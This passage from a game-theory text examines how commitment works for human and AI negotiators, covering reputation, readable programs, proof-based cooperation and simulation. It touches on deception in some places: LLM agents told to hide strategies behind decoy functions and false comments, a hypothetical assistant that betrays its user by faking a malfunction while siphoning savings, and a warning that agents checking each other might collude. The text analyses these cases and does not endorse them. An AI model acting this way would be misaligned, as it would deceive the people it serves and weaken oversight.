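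If the seller's record has raised her chance of being obstinate to 10 per cent while the buyer's is still 1 per cent, she would need only about 30 weeks to convince him completely, and he would need 60 to convince her. Because he would need longer, in equilibrium he gives in at the start with a probability of 90 per cent. If he doesn't, his chance of being obstinate rises to 10 per cent and they continue as equals. A flexible seller now expects 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66, more than double the 30 she expected before, even though 90 per cent of people with her record are still bluffing.

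A larger demand weakens the seller's position, because the buyer loses more by giving in and will hold out longer. Being more patient strengthens her position. Abreu and Gul show that if the parties can imitate many different degrees of obstinacy, delay disappears as truly obstinate people become vanishingly rare. The shares then depend only on patience, so a party that loses value from delay half as fast as the other gets two-thirds.

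Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested this model in the laboratory by adding obstinate types to the game. Their subjects imitated those types, as the theory predicts, but they made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than it predicts. Some other subjects opened with demands that gave the obstinate types what they wanted. People evidently see the advantage of looking stubborn but don't judge very well when to stop, so the model is better at predicting who will bluff than how much time they will lose by it.

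### General Electric's single offer

For much of the 1950s and 1960s, General Electric made announcements that were hard to abandon, and it had a reputation for keeping to them. Lemuel Boulware, the executive who ran its labour relations after a damaging strike in 1946, disliked the usual practice of opening low and conceding under pressure because he thought it taught workers that only the union's threats had won them their raise. Under the method that critics called Boulwarism, the company studied wages, costs and what its employees wanted, then made a single offer that it called "firm and fair". It said it was holding nothing back and would change the offer only if the union produced new facts. It also promoted the offer directly to employees in a large publicity campaign, so a later concession to the union would have contradicted what it had told its whole workforce.

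In 1960 the International Union of Electrical Workers went on strike against such an offer from General Electric. The strike collapsed after about three weeks, and the union accepted essentially what the company had proposed. The union had also complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the American law requiring employers and unions to bargain in good faith. In 1964 the board ruled that General Electric had broken that law, citing the company's overall approach and particular acts, such as withholding information and going around the national union to deal with local branches.

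A divided federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1969, in *NLRB v. General Electric*. The court objected that the company had combined take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with such a public show of firmness that it had made itself unable to change its position. On Schelling's account, that inability makes the tactic work. The court did not forbid firm offers in themselves, and the law did not require the company to make concessions. An ordinary seller has no comparable duty to bargain in good faith, so the ruling would not stop her from using the same tactic.

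The company's reputation for never moving had worked against one union that could not hold out. The unions adapted by coordinating their bargaining, and in the autumn of 1969 they started a strike that lasted more than three months. This time the company improved its offer before they settled.

Even the earlier success may owe less to firmness than it seems. *Negotiation as a learning process* discusses the possibility, which it associates with Boulware, that market conditions leave so little room for bargaining that the talks are mostly for show. If he was right, his single offer was close to what haggling would have produced, and the union gave up little by accepting it.

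### Agents that can change their names

General Electric could not escape its bargaining record, because it ran many factories under one name and faced the same unions every few years. The owner of a software agent may be able to replace it in an afternoon, so the buyer has to ask who would suffer if the agent backed down.

A deposit that the owner forfeits works as well for an agent as for a human negotiator, because she loses the money even if she renames the agent. The third party holding the deposit must be able to see the final price and must have no reason to quietly release her from the commitment. The union official's situation is harder to reproduce, because losing his post hurts him, while an owner who retires an agent and starts another loses almost nothing. She could instruct the agent to treat a retreat as a loss of 25, and it would then refuse offers below 35 at no cost to her.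 But the buyer would need evidence that she had given that instruction and left it in place.

A penalty attached to the agent's name cannot exceed the cost of getting a new name. Suppose a retreat would ruin the agent's rating on a trading platform, costing the seller 25 in lost business. If the seller can open a new account for 2, the penalty is only 2, so the buyer offers 12 instead of 35.

An owner can drop the name of an agent that has conceded, but she can't so easily acquire the name of one that has held out through fifty negotiations. Easily replaced names therefore weaken a reputation for obstinacy mostly by making newcomers less believable, since any of them may be an old agent with a bad record. A long record of refusals is still evidence of obstinacy if the refusals were real, because a flexible seller who turns down a genuine offer of 50 gives up 40. If she stages the refusal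 between two agents of her own, she gives up nothing, and the record looks the same. She could also build the record with a firm agent and then run a flexible one under its name.

Copying an agent can even strengthen a reputation. Suppose one owner uses the same agent in many negotiations and buyers learn of every deal. Accepting an offer of 50 today instead of refusing it gains her 40, but if later buyers then offer 50 instead of 70, she loses 20 on each of their deals. With three or more such deals to come, she does better to refuse, even if no contract or penalty holds her to it. This works only if later buyers believe they face the same policy as the first buyer did. If the owner can give each buyer a differently configured agent, a concession by one agent reveals little about the others, even if they share a name.

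## Letting the opponent read the policy

A reputation is evidence of what an agent did in the past, but the owner may since have given the same name to a different agent. The agent's program is more direct evidence of how it will act. Suppose the seller's agent runs a single line of code that accepts any offer of 70 or more and rejects anything lower. A buyer who reads that line knows how the agent will answer every offer. If he is sure that the agent will run it, he offers 70, without needing to know about the seller's temper, her record or what she would lose by giving in.

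### Programs that read each other

If the buyer also bargains through software, each program can read the other. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the standard model of this in 2004. Two owners each write a program to play a game for them and submit it without having seen the other's. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs a move. The two moves determine the payoffs, as if the owners had made them in person.

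A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither owner gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. The model assumes that every program eventually stops and gives an answer. It also assumes that the text each program receives is the text that runs, so the match probability m is 1. (How an owner could prove this in practice is a separate problem.)

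Susan and Roberto, the partners in Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, get 7 each if both choose high effort and 6 each if both choose low, but each is tempted to shirk. They can use such programs to remove the temptation. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that compares the other program's text with its own. It chooses high effort if the two are identical, character for character, and low effort otherwise. If both partners submit it, both get 7. If Susan submits a program that shirks, its text is different, so Roberto's program chooses low effort and she gets 6 at most.

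Readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Both partners could instead submit programs that ignore their input and choose low effort, which is also an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that the same construction preserves every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises.

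The exact-copy program also fails over trivial differences. If Roberto's programmer adds a blank line or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and the partners get 6 each, although both meant to cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tried a looser test. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write pairs of programs designed to cooperate with similar programs, without coordinating the two programs in a pair. Over ten pairs and 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. But cooperating with similar programs is risky, because a program can resemble its opponent in everything except the line that chooses the move.

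### Cooperating on proof

In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that look for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do, instead of comparing texts. Their analysis gave the programs unlimited computing time. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a version that searches only for proofs of at most k characters. In the partnership, this program would search for a proof that the other program will choose high effort when paired with it. It would choose high effort if it found one and low effort otherwise.

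Nobody can exploit this program, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. It chooses high effort only when it has a proof that the other program will do the same, so its owner is never the only one making the effort.

When two copies of the program meet, both cooperate if k is large enough, even though each chooses high effort only if it first proves that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed incorrectly that both searches would run out without finding a proof and neither program would cooperate.

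The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain claim has a proof, then the claim is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both copies choose high effort. If it has a short proof, both programs will find the proof and choose high effort, which makes the claim true. The proof system can establish this from the code, so by Löb's theorem the claim has a proof, and the programs find it.

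The argument for the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, both copies choose high effort". Suppose S has a proof. Then one can extend it into a proof that both copies choose high effort, which the copies will find and act on. So if S has a proof, both copies choose high effort. This is S itself, so we have proved S. Since S has a proof, both copies choose high effort. Critch and colleagues' version also tracks the length of each proof to ensure the programs can find it within their limit.

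A program that chooses high effort by default, and low effort only if it can prove that the other program will choose low, does worse against a copy of itself. By the same theorem, each copy can prove that the other will choose low effort, so both choose low.

The proof-based program is less brittle than the exact-copy program because its proof concerns what the other program does, and programs with different source code can behave the same way. Two programs can therefore cooperate even if they use different programming languages, names and comments. The proof-based program also cooperates with a program that always chooses high effort, which the exact-copy program would not cooperate with. Cooperation remains likely even when neither program is certain to choose high effort. If each program chooses high effort 95 per cent of the time once it has proved that the other will do so at least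 that often, then both choose high effort together at least 90 per cent of the time.

A blind search through all possible proofs takes exponentially longer as the proofs get longer, although an owner can have her program try the most likely proof first. The other program also has to be simple enough to analyse. Critch and colleagues point out that an opponent made of "spaghetti code" gets no reward, even if it would have cooperated. A buyer could likewise offer 70 if he can prove that the seller's agent would reject less, and 10 otherwise. This would give the seller a good reason to keep her program simple enough for him to analyse.

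### When both sides publish a demand

Readable programs help Susan and Roberto because both prefer 7 to 6. Dividing 100 is harder because any change in the price that helps one side hurts the other.

Suppose the seller publishes "reject below 70" and the buyer, at the same time, publishes "offer 10". Neither rule depends on the other. The buyer's program offers 10, the seller's program rejects it, and there is no deal. Both sides have committed publicly, but because they are already bound, neither can respond to the other's rule.

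Each may have had a sensible reason for doing this. If the seller expects the buyer's program to adapt to hers, a fixed demand is her best choice, and the same is true for the buyer. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Each person prefers a different time and expects the other's program to give way only to a program that never yields. Each person's best reply is therefore a program that never yields, so both submit one and they don't meet.

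A conditional rule can avoid the clash. The buyer's program could read the seller's, find the lowest offer it accepts, and make that offer as long as something is left for the buyer. It would offer 70 to the firm agent and 10 to the flexible one, getting a deal whenever one was possible. But a seller who expects this rule will publish "reject below 99" and leave the buyer with 1. The buyer would have done better if the seller had known in advance that he would not read her program, because she would have gained nothing from a high demand.

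The two sides can also avoid the clash without either giving in to every demand, by submitting a matching pair of programs. The buyer's program offers 55 if the seller's program is its agreed partner, and 10 if it isn't. The seller's program accepts 55 from its agreed partner and rejects anything below 70 from any other program. Together they settle at 55. If the seller submits a greedier program instead, the buyer's program offers her 10. If the buyer submits a stingier one, he has to pay 70 or go without. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. (They could make it less brittle by having each program prove that the other will settle at 55, instead of checking its text.)

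Unfortunately, the same construction works for 40 or 65, and for every price from 10 to 100 if the seller's program rejects anything below 100 from a program that isn't its partner. These are the same prices that were Nash equilibria before either side committed. Subgame perfection left only 10, but a seller who has submitted a program can no longer back down, so the other prices are possible again. Each price is stable once both sides expect it, but the programs don't determine which price they will expect. If the seller submits her program for 65 and the buyer submits his for 45, the programs don't match and there is no deal.

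DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial remedy called a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to both programs that leaves neither side worse off than the original programs would have, whatever those were. Each side keeps its preferred program as a default and adds a renegotiation step. If both programs have this step, they first work out what their defaults would do. If the result is wasteful, as it is with "offer 10" and "reject below 70", and both programs name the same better outcome, such as a price of 40, they carry out that outcome. Otherwise they follow their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that adding some form of this step leaves a player no worse off, provided that the other side doesn't treat a program differently just because it includes the step. Under similar assumptions, a player also loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate at least to the point where she gets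 what her worst efficient outcome would give her. In the scheduling example, this guarantees that the meeting takes place, if only at a third time that is neither side's first choice. In the running example, it guarantees no improvement, because the most one-sided deals leave the seller with 10 or the buyer with 0, which is what they get without a deal. The two sides would still have to settle on 40 in some other way.

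### Programs that are only partly visible

An owner may not want to publish her whole program, and the other side may know only which company's model she uses. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. It depends on the opponent's actual program but need not identify it.

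How much this helps depends on which programs the other side can tell apart. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the other side but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, at least when nobody randomises, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game. In the running example, if a firm agent and a flexible one look the same to the buyer, he learns no more from reading the program than from hearing "70 or nothing".

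Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes as more of the program becomes visible. They had eight short programs play the prisoner's dilemma. These included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, the proof-based program and several that simulate their opponent. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player lost 1. Each program determined which of its possible opponents it would cooperate with and added up their probabilities. It cooperated if the total reached a threshold, which the researchers call its caution.

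Transparency here is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). One method of blurring the programs made each program easiest to confuse with others that behave like it, and the other made it easiest to confuse with others whose code looks like it. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Similar behaviour blurred | Similar code blurred |
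|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at the threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and similar behaviour blurred, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, and full cooperation became possible at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation at or above the threshold, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium there, and none did below it. Duclaux and colleagues warn that AI agents whose job is to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

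These results come from eight tiny programs, so the thresholds would not carry over to real agents. The results also depend on an unsolved question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that such proofs are too long for the programs to find. When they assumed the opposite, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency. But the more cautious programs could also cooperate at some lower levels, with gaps where they couldn't, so a small increase in transparency sometimes ended their cooperation.

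This measure of transparency counts how much a belief reveals about the opponent's identity in general, but a buyer needs to know one particular fact, the lowest price the seller will accept. The programs "reject below 70" and "reject below 10" differ by a single character. A description that doesn't distinguish between similar programs could rule out nearly every other program the seller might have written and still leave the buyer unable to tell these two apart.

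### Language models as readers and writers

Even experts can misread a program of a few lines. One such program defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and cooperates otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues proved, with a computer checking every step, that it defects against every opponent once its search limit is large enough. Critch and colleagues had set the program as an exercise, marked as easy, and their answer was that it cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. That answer seems right because such an opponent never defects, but in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof that the program will defect would therefore also prove the statement, which would make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

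A buyer might use a language model to read the policy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested twelve models on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. It did just as well after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names, and it still scored 84.2 per cent after they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Models did much worse when they had to answer without reasoning first. Mistral Small, for example, scored 40 per cent without reasoning and 80 per cent when it could think step by step. Programs that act partly at random were harder to predict.

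These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But even the best of them answered a yes-or-no question incorrectly for about one program in eight, and nobody had written the code to mislead them. The researchers determined the correct answers by running the programs.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each match, both sides saw the other's program and could write a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive their opponents where it helped, including through the way they wrote their code. According to another language model that judged the programs, the deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.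 They did not earn much more than their opponents, though.

One deceptive agent played a game in which two players collect coins on a small grid. It had worked out that its opponent followed a simple, predictable rule, and it planned to simulate the opponent's next step before choosing its own. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished program contained neither, and anyone who followed the code could see the loop that tries each move and predicts the opponent's reply.

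A decoy and false comments don't affect what the program does, so they would have fooled only a careless reader. Hiding names barely reduced the better models' performance in the first experiment. A more serious worry is code that behaves as it appears to in ordinary cases but differently in a rare case the reader overlooks. A proof deals with this better than careful reading because it covers every case.

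### Code that people can read and weights that they can't

It is easy to prove what the seller's one-line program will do, because it compares the offer with 70 and rejects anything lower, whatever else the buyer writes. A large language model has no such line. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted in training. Even if the seller published all of them, the buyer could not tell from reading them whether the agent would accept 69. The agent's answer might also depend on how he words the offer. He could run the model to find out, but that would show him only how it responds to the offers he tries.

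A neural network's weights are in theory a program like any other, but Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that a wide gap remains between their toy programs and large networks. They hope that research into the inner workings of these networks will eventually let other agents reason about what the networks will do.

The exact-copy test is brittle, but it is the only one that can be applied to weights without modifying the test, because two files can be compared without understanding their contents. It would be useful in the partnership, where Susan and Roberto face the same choice. It is less useful to a buyer who discovers that the seller's agent has the same weights as his own, because the two agents have different roles and probably different instructions.

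The seller can avoid much of the problem by having a language model conduct the conversation while a short program that the buyer can read decides which prices to accept. The agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments worked similarly. A language model wrote the program, but the program made the moves, so an opponent didn't need to understand the model. The buyer then only has to check that no deal can go through without the program's approval. A program that checks only the price doesn't protect the other terms. If the language model can also agree to repairs, delivery or payment terms, the buyer can offer 70 and ask for 30 worth of extras, and the program will accept.

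## Letting the opponent run the policy

If a buyer can't tell from an agent's weights whether it would accept 69, the buyer can offer 69 to a copy of the agent and see. This check, called simulation, doesn't require understanding how the agent works, so it works the same way on a one-line program and a large language model, provided the copy has the same instructions and settings as the original.

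In the running example, the buyer needs at most seven runs to find the lowest whole number that the agent accepts, if he is sure that an agent that accepts one offer also accepts every higher one. He starts with 50, moves to 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. If he isn't sure the agent is consistent in this way, he has to try every whole number from 0 to 100.

Suppose for now that the agent can't tell a test from a real negotiation, and that the seller deploys exactly what she handed over, so that m is 1. A simulation still usually takes resources, such as a programmer's time, and the buyer has to decide whether it is worth running. The seller's gain from letting him simulate the agent depends on that decision.

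### Paying to check

The main example in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* is about trust rather than price. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage them. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, and she and Bobble get $25,000 each. But Bobble may have instructed it to betray her by pretending to malfunction while it siphons off the money, in which case she loses $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. If she walks out, both get nothing.

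Without simulation, Bobble does better by betraying Alice whenever she trusts it, since it gets 150 instead of 25. Alice expects this and walks out, so each side misses a gain of 25.

Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer 7 to run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and learn whether the assistant will cooperate. She trusts it if it will and walks out otherwise. The ideal outcome, in which she always checks and Bobble always cooperates, isn't an equilibrium, because if Bobble always cooperated, she would save the 7 and trust the assistant without checking. But if she always did that, Bobble would betray her. So in any equilibrium where they do business, both have to randomise.

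Let q be the probability that Bobble submits a treacherous assistant. If Alice trusts blindly, her expected payoff is 25(1 − q) − 100q, or 25 − 125q. If she simulates, it is 25(1 − q) − 7, or 18 − 25q, because she walks out on a treacherous assistant and loses only the fee. She is willing to mix the two only if their expected payoffs are equal. This happens when the expected loss she avoids by simulating, 100q, equals the fee of 7, so q is 7/100.

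Alice's probabilities have to leave Bobble indifferent between a cooperative assistant and a treacherous one. A cooperative assistant earns Bobble 25 whether or not Alice simulates it first. A treacherous one earns Bobble 150 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates it. The expected payoffs are equal if she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, and simulates with probability 5/6.

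Alice's average gain is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, and Bobble's is 25. Both do better than the 0 they got before. Alice still loses her savings in about 1.2 per cent of cases, when she trusts blindly and Bobble has chosen to betray her.

If the check costs c instead of 7, the same calculation gives a betrayal rate of c/100 and a gain for Alice of 25 − 1.25c. Her gain falls to zero at a cost of 20, so this equilibrium needs a cost of at most 20. Alice checks five times in six at any cost between 0 and 20, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. As the cost falls, Bobble betrays her less often, and at a cost of 1 it does so only 1 per cent of the time. Bobble earns 25 at any cost in this range, so it has no reason of its own to make its code easier to test, though Alice would gain if it did.

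The bad outcome also remains possible. If Alice expects Bobble to betray her at least 72 per cent of the time, she expects a simulation to find a cooperative assistant at most 28 per cent of the time. The simulation is then worth at most 0.28 × 25 = 7 to her, so running it leaves her no better off and she walks out without doing so. Bobble then gets nothing, whatever it submits, so it has no reason to behave better.

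### Who gains from an open agent

If Alice made money by running the assistant to check it, she would do so every time. Bobble would then know that she would respond to whatever it submitted. This would make Bobble the leader, who commits first, and Alice the follower, who responds to what she learns of the commitment. A leader picks the policy that brings the most favourable response, so Bobble would always cooperate. If checking is free, this is still an equilibrium, but there may be others. If checking is too expensive to be worthwhile, the game is the same as if Alice couldn't check.

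The seller in the running example also wants to lead. If she knows the buyer will run her agent before making his offer, she deploys the firm agent and gets 70 instead of 10.

The buyer loses the 60 that the seller gains, even if simulation is free and optional. Once the seller expects him to simulate her agent, refusing to do so doesn't help him, because the firm agent is already in place and would reject an offer of 10. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* describes a small game with the same structure, in which the simulator gets 2 when simulation is impossible and 1 in the equilibrium that free simulation adds.

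As with reading the seller's program, the buyer would do better if she knew in advance that he couldn't look. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people recognize this. Players in a simple bargaining experiment could commit to not seeing the other player's demand. They learned to do so, but only after a substantial time, so a buyer new to such agents may well look even though he would do better not to.

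The seller's advantage also depends on the theory's assumption that the simulator always makes the best reply to what he finds. If the buyer had already bound himself to offer no more than 40, he would find the firm agent, offer 40 anyway, and leave her with 10.

Bobble's openness helped both sides because only distrust was keeping them from a profit. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* contains a general theorem about such cases. Suppose both sides would do better if the simulated party could commit to an action than in any equilibrium without commitment. Then, apart from some games with ties in the payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that both prefer to all the old ones, provided it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The theorem doesn't cover the buyer and the seller, since he already gets 90 when she can't commit.

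When the two sides' interests are completely opposed, only the simulator can gain. Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 10 and the other tries to guess it, winning 1 from him if she succeeds and paying him 1 if she fails. She loses 0.8 on average without simulation, but wins 1 every time if she can simulate him for free.

A seller with a flexible agent can be in a similar position to the player who picks the number. Suppose nine sellers in ten have firm agents, so buyers offer 70 to any seller whose agent is closed, meaning that they can't run it. A seller with a flexible agent then gets 70 if she keeps it closed and 10 if a buyer runs it, but refusing a test may reveal that her agent is flexible. Sellers with firm agents lose nothing by opening them, and if they all do, buyers will conclude that any closed agent is flexible and offer its seller 10. She can keep getting 70 only if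 enough sellers with firm agents also refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets. If at least two in three closed agents are firm, offering 10 earns a buyer 90 at most a third of the time, which is no better on average than offering 70 and keeping 30.

Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another example from the same paper, one player proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The second player would keep his profit in an account with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the first player wouldn't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send her to jail, so the business goes ahead. But if she can easily simulate him, she can learn the password and steal the money. He expects this and turns down the business, so neither earns the 100. A seller has a similar problem if the buyer could also use a copy of her agent to learn about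 her other customers or her minimum prices for other goods.

In some games, both sides do best when simulation has a moderate cost, because one of them would refuse to play if the simulator never ran the simulation and the other would refuse if she always ran it. No known method can quickly determine, for every large game, whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both sides as every existing one, because the problem is *co-NP-hard*.

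### When nobody bothers to look

If the buyer is sure that the seller has deployed a firm agent, he will offer 70 without paying to check. But if she knows that he won't check, she no longer needs the firm agent. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied this problem. (A Stackelberg game is one with a leader and a follower.)

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) shows how it arises in a game where two companies sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The table gives the leader's profit first and the follower's second.

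| | Follower produces a moderate amount | Follower produces little |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader produces a lot | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice for free, the leader produces a lot, the follower responds by producing little, and the leader gets 7. If the follower can't see it, the leader does better by producing a moderate amount than a lot, whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also produces a moderate amount, so each gets 6, which is 1 less than the leader gets when the follower sees its choice.

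Suppose the follower has to pay a small fee, e, to see the leader's choice. If the follower is certain the leader has produced a lot, it saves the fee and produces little. But then the leader would rather switch to a moderate amount and get 10, so this can't be an equilibrium. If the follower is certain the leader has produced a moderate amount, it also saves the fee and both get 6, which is an equilibrium. Várdy showed that as long as neither side randomises, the leader loses the whole benefit of commitment, however small the fee.

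Randomising can restore the benefit. Suppose the leader usually produces a lot but chooses a moderate amount with probability e/2. When it does, a follower who produces little without looking gets 4 instead of 6, so looking is worth 2 × e/2 on average, which equals the fee. Suppose also that the follower looks three times in four. When the leader chooses a moderate amount, it gets 6 if the follower looks and 10 if the follower doesn't, an average of 7. It also gets 7 by producing a lot, so neither side can gain by changing its odds. The leader averages 7, the same as if the follower always looked for free. With a fee of 0.1, the leader only has to depart from its commitment 5 per cent of the time to keep the follower looking, much as Bobble's 7 per cent rate of betrayal keeps Alice checking.

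*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) summarizes Várdy's finding that commitment can work in two-player games with a finite number of actions if the cost of observing it is low enough. But there is also an equilibrium in which nobody observes it.

There are also games in which the leader can't randomise convincingly. Morgan and Várdy consider two pressure groups that spend money to win a favourable law, where each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Given how the follower will behave, the leader has a single best amount to spend, and always spends it because randomising would sometimes pick a worse one. The follower can work this amount out and doesn't pay to look, so the leader does no better than if both had moved at the same time. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) extends this result to many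 standard models of competition between companies.

The result is different if the follower pays to see what the leader achieved rather than how hard it tried. The 2005 paper compares this to a long jump. The second jumper may guess how much effort the first one made, but luck also affects the distance, so he still has a reason to look. If looking is cheap enough, the leader keeps the whole benefit of commitment.

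A seller's agent that runs on a language model seems closer to the long jump. Even if the buyer is certain that the seller told it to reject anything below 70, her instruction doesn't completely determine what it will do, so he can learn something from running it. He would have less reason to run a one-line program, because he could work out what it does from what she wanted.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object more broadly that the argument against the value of commitment requires the follower to be completely certain about something it hasn't seen. In practice, they argue, there is always some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. The 2013 paper by Morgan and Várdy supports this, since commitment regains its value in their models once the players are less than fully rational. But the doubt has to be large enough to justify the fee for looking. In the table's game, a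 follower who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the leader has produced a moderate amount gains only 0.02 on average by looking, so it won't pay the fee of 0.1.

In the running example, rare checks can be enough. Suppose one buyer in 100 is careless and always offers 40. A firm agent rejects this offer, which costs the seller 30, so she would prefer a flexible agent if nobody ever checked. The other buyers normally offer 70, but if they run the agent first and find it flexible, they offer 10, which costs her 60. She is indifferent between the two agents if these buyers check about one time in 200. If a check costs them 1, they are indifferent between checking and not checking when the seller deploys a flexible agent one time in 60, because finding one saves them 60. In this equilibrium, nearly every buyer offers 70 without checking, and the seller almost always deploys the firm agent.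 There is also an equilibrium in which she always deploys the flexible agent and the other buyers offer 10 without checking.

### Agents that act at random

In the trust game, Alice learned from the simulation exactly what the assistant would do. If the assistant makes random choices, a copy may choose differently. Programs often produce "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, called a seed, and anyone who has the program and the seed can predict the result. But if the deployed assistant uses a fresh seed or takes its random numbers from physical noise, Alice can at best learn from a copy how likely the assistant is to cooperate.

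The difference matters a great deal in Alice's case. Suppose Bobble submits an assistant that cooperates 99 per cent of the time and betrays her otherwise. Even if she discovers these odds, she will trust it, because she still expects to gain 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 × 100 = 23.75. Bobble's expected gain rises from 25 to 26.25. Bobble can gain more by lowering the rate of cooperation to 98 per cent, and so on down to 80 per cent, where Bobble expects 50 if Alice trusts the assistant and she expects 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0.

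Alice would then have no way to earn back the 7 she spent on the simulation, so she doesn't simulate. Bobble would betray her if she played without simulating, so she walks out, as she did at the start. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* proves this for a game with slightly different payoffs, in which the rate of cooperation falls to 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent. Bobble would therefore benefit from giving up the unpredictability. If it could commit to a particular seed and give it to Alice, she could again learn exactly what it would do by simulating it.

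Alice can also protect herself if she has the option of trusting the assistant only partly. In the paper's version, full trust pays each side 20 if the assistant cooperates. If it doesn't, Alice loses 100 and the other side gains 100. Partial trust pays each side 10 if the assistant cooperates, and if it doesn't, Alice loses only 25 and the other side gains 25. The fee for a simulation is 2. Full trust now has to be at least as good for Alice as partial trust, not just as good as walking out, so the assistant must cooperate at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2 per cent. At that rate she expects to gain 5.9, which covers the fee.

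In the resulting equilibrium, the company submits the 88.2 per cent assistant 92 per cent of the time and one that always betrays Alice the other 8 per cent. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the assistant partial trust without checking. On average she gains about 3.4 and the company about 17.2. Simulation helps here because Alice has a reasonable alternative to full trust. The paper also shows that simulation can help when the two sides need to trust each other and coordinate on one of several joint projects.

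Unpredictable randomness helps when the simulated party has something to hide. The second player in the password example can let his agent draw the password at random, so a copy would draw a different one. The first player can then check whether the agent will cooperate without learning how to rob the second player. In some games, simulation helps both sides if it reveals only the agent's probabilities, but not if it also reveals the outcome of each draw.

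Another theorem in the paper limits when simulation can help both sides, but it doesn't cover a seller who can commit to rejecting offers. According to the theorem, if the simulator can learn only probabilities and the simulated agent sees the simulator's move before acting, simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both sides. The seller's agent does see the offer before it answers, but the theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses a reply when another would be better for both sides. Rejecting an offer of 50 violates that assumption, since it leaves the seller with 10 and the buyer with 0, and both would do better if the seller accepted.

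Her agent doesn't have to be perfectly consistent either. Suppose it accepts any offer of 70 or more, and lower offers 20 per cent of the time. An offer of 10 would then earn the buyer 0.2 × 90 = 18 on average, and the other low offers would earn him no more than that, so he still prefers to offer 70 and keep 30.

### What a finite number of runs can show

The theory assumes that the simulator learns the agent's exact probabilities. In practice, he has to estimate them by running the agent repeatedly and counting the results. Suppose the buyer offers 60 in 300 independent runs and the agent rejects it every time. If the agent accepted such offers 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 rejections would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, and it would be even smaller at a higher acceptance rate. The buyer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the acceptance rate is below about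 1 per cent.

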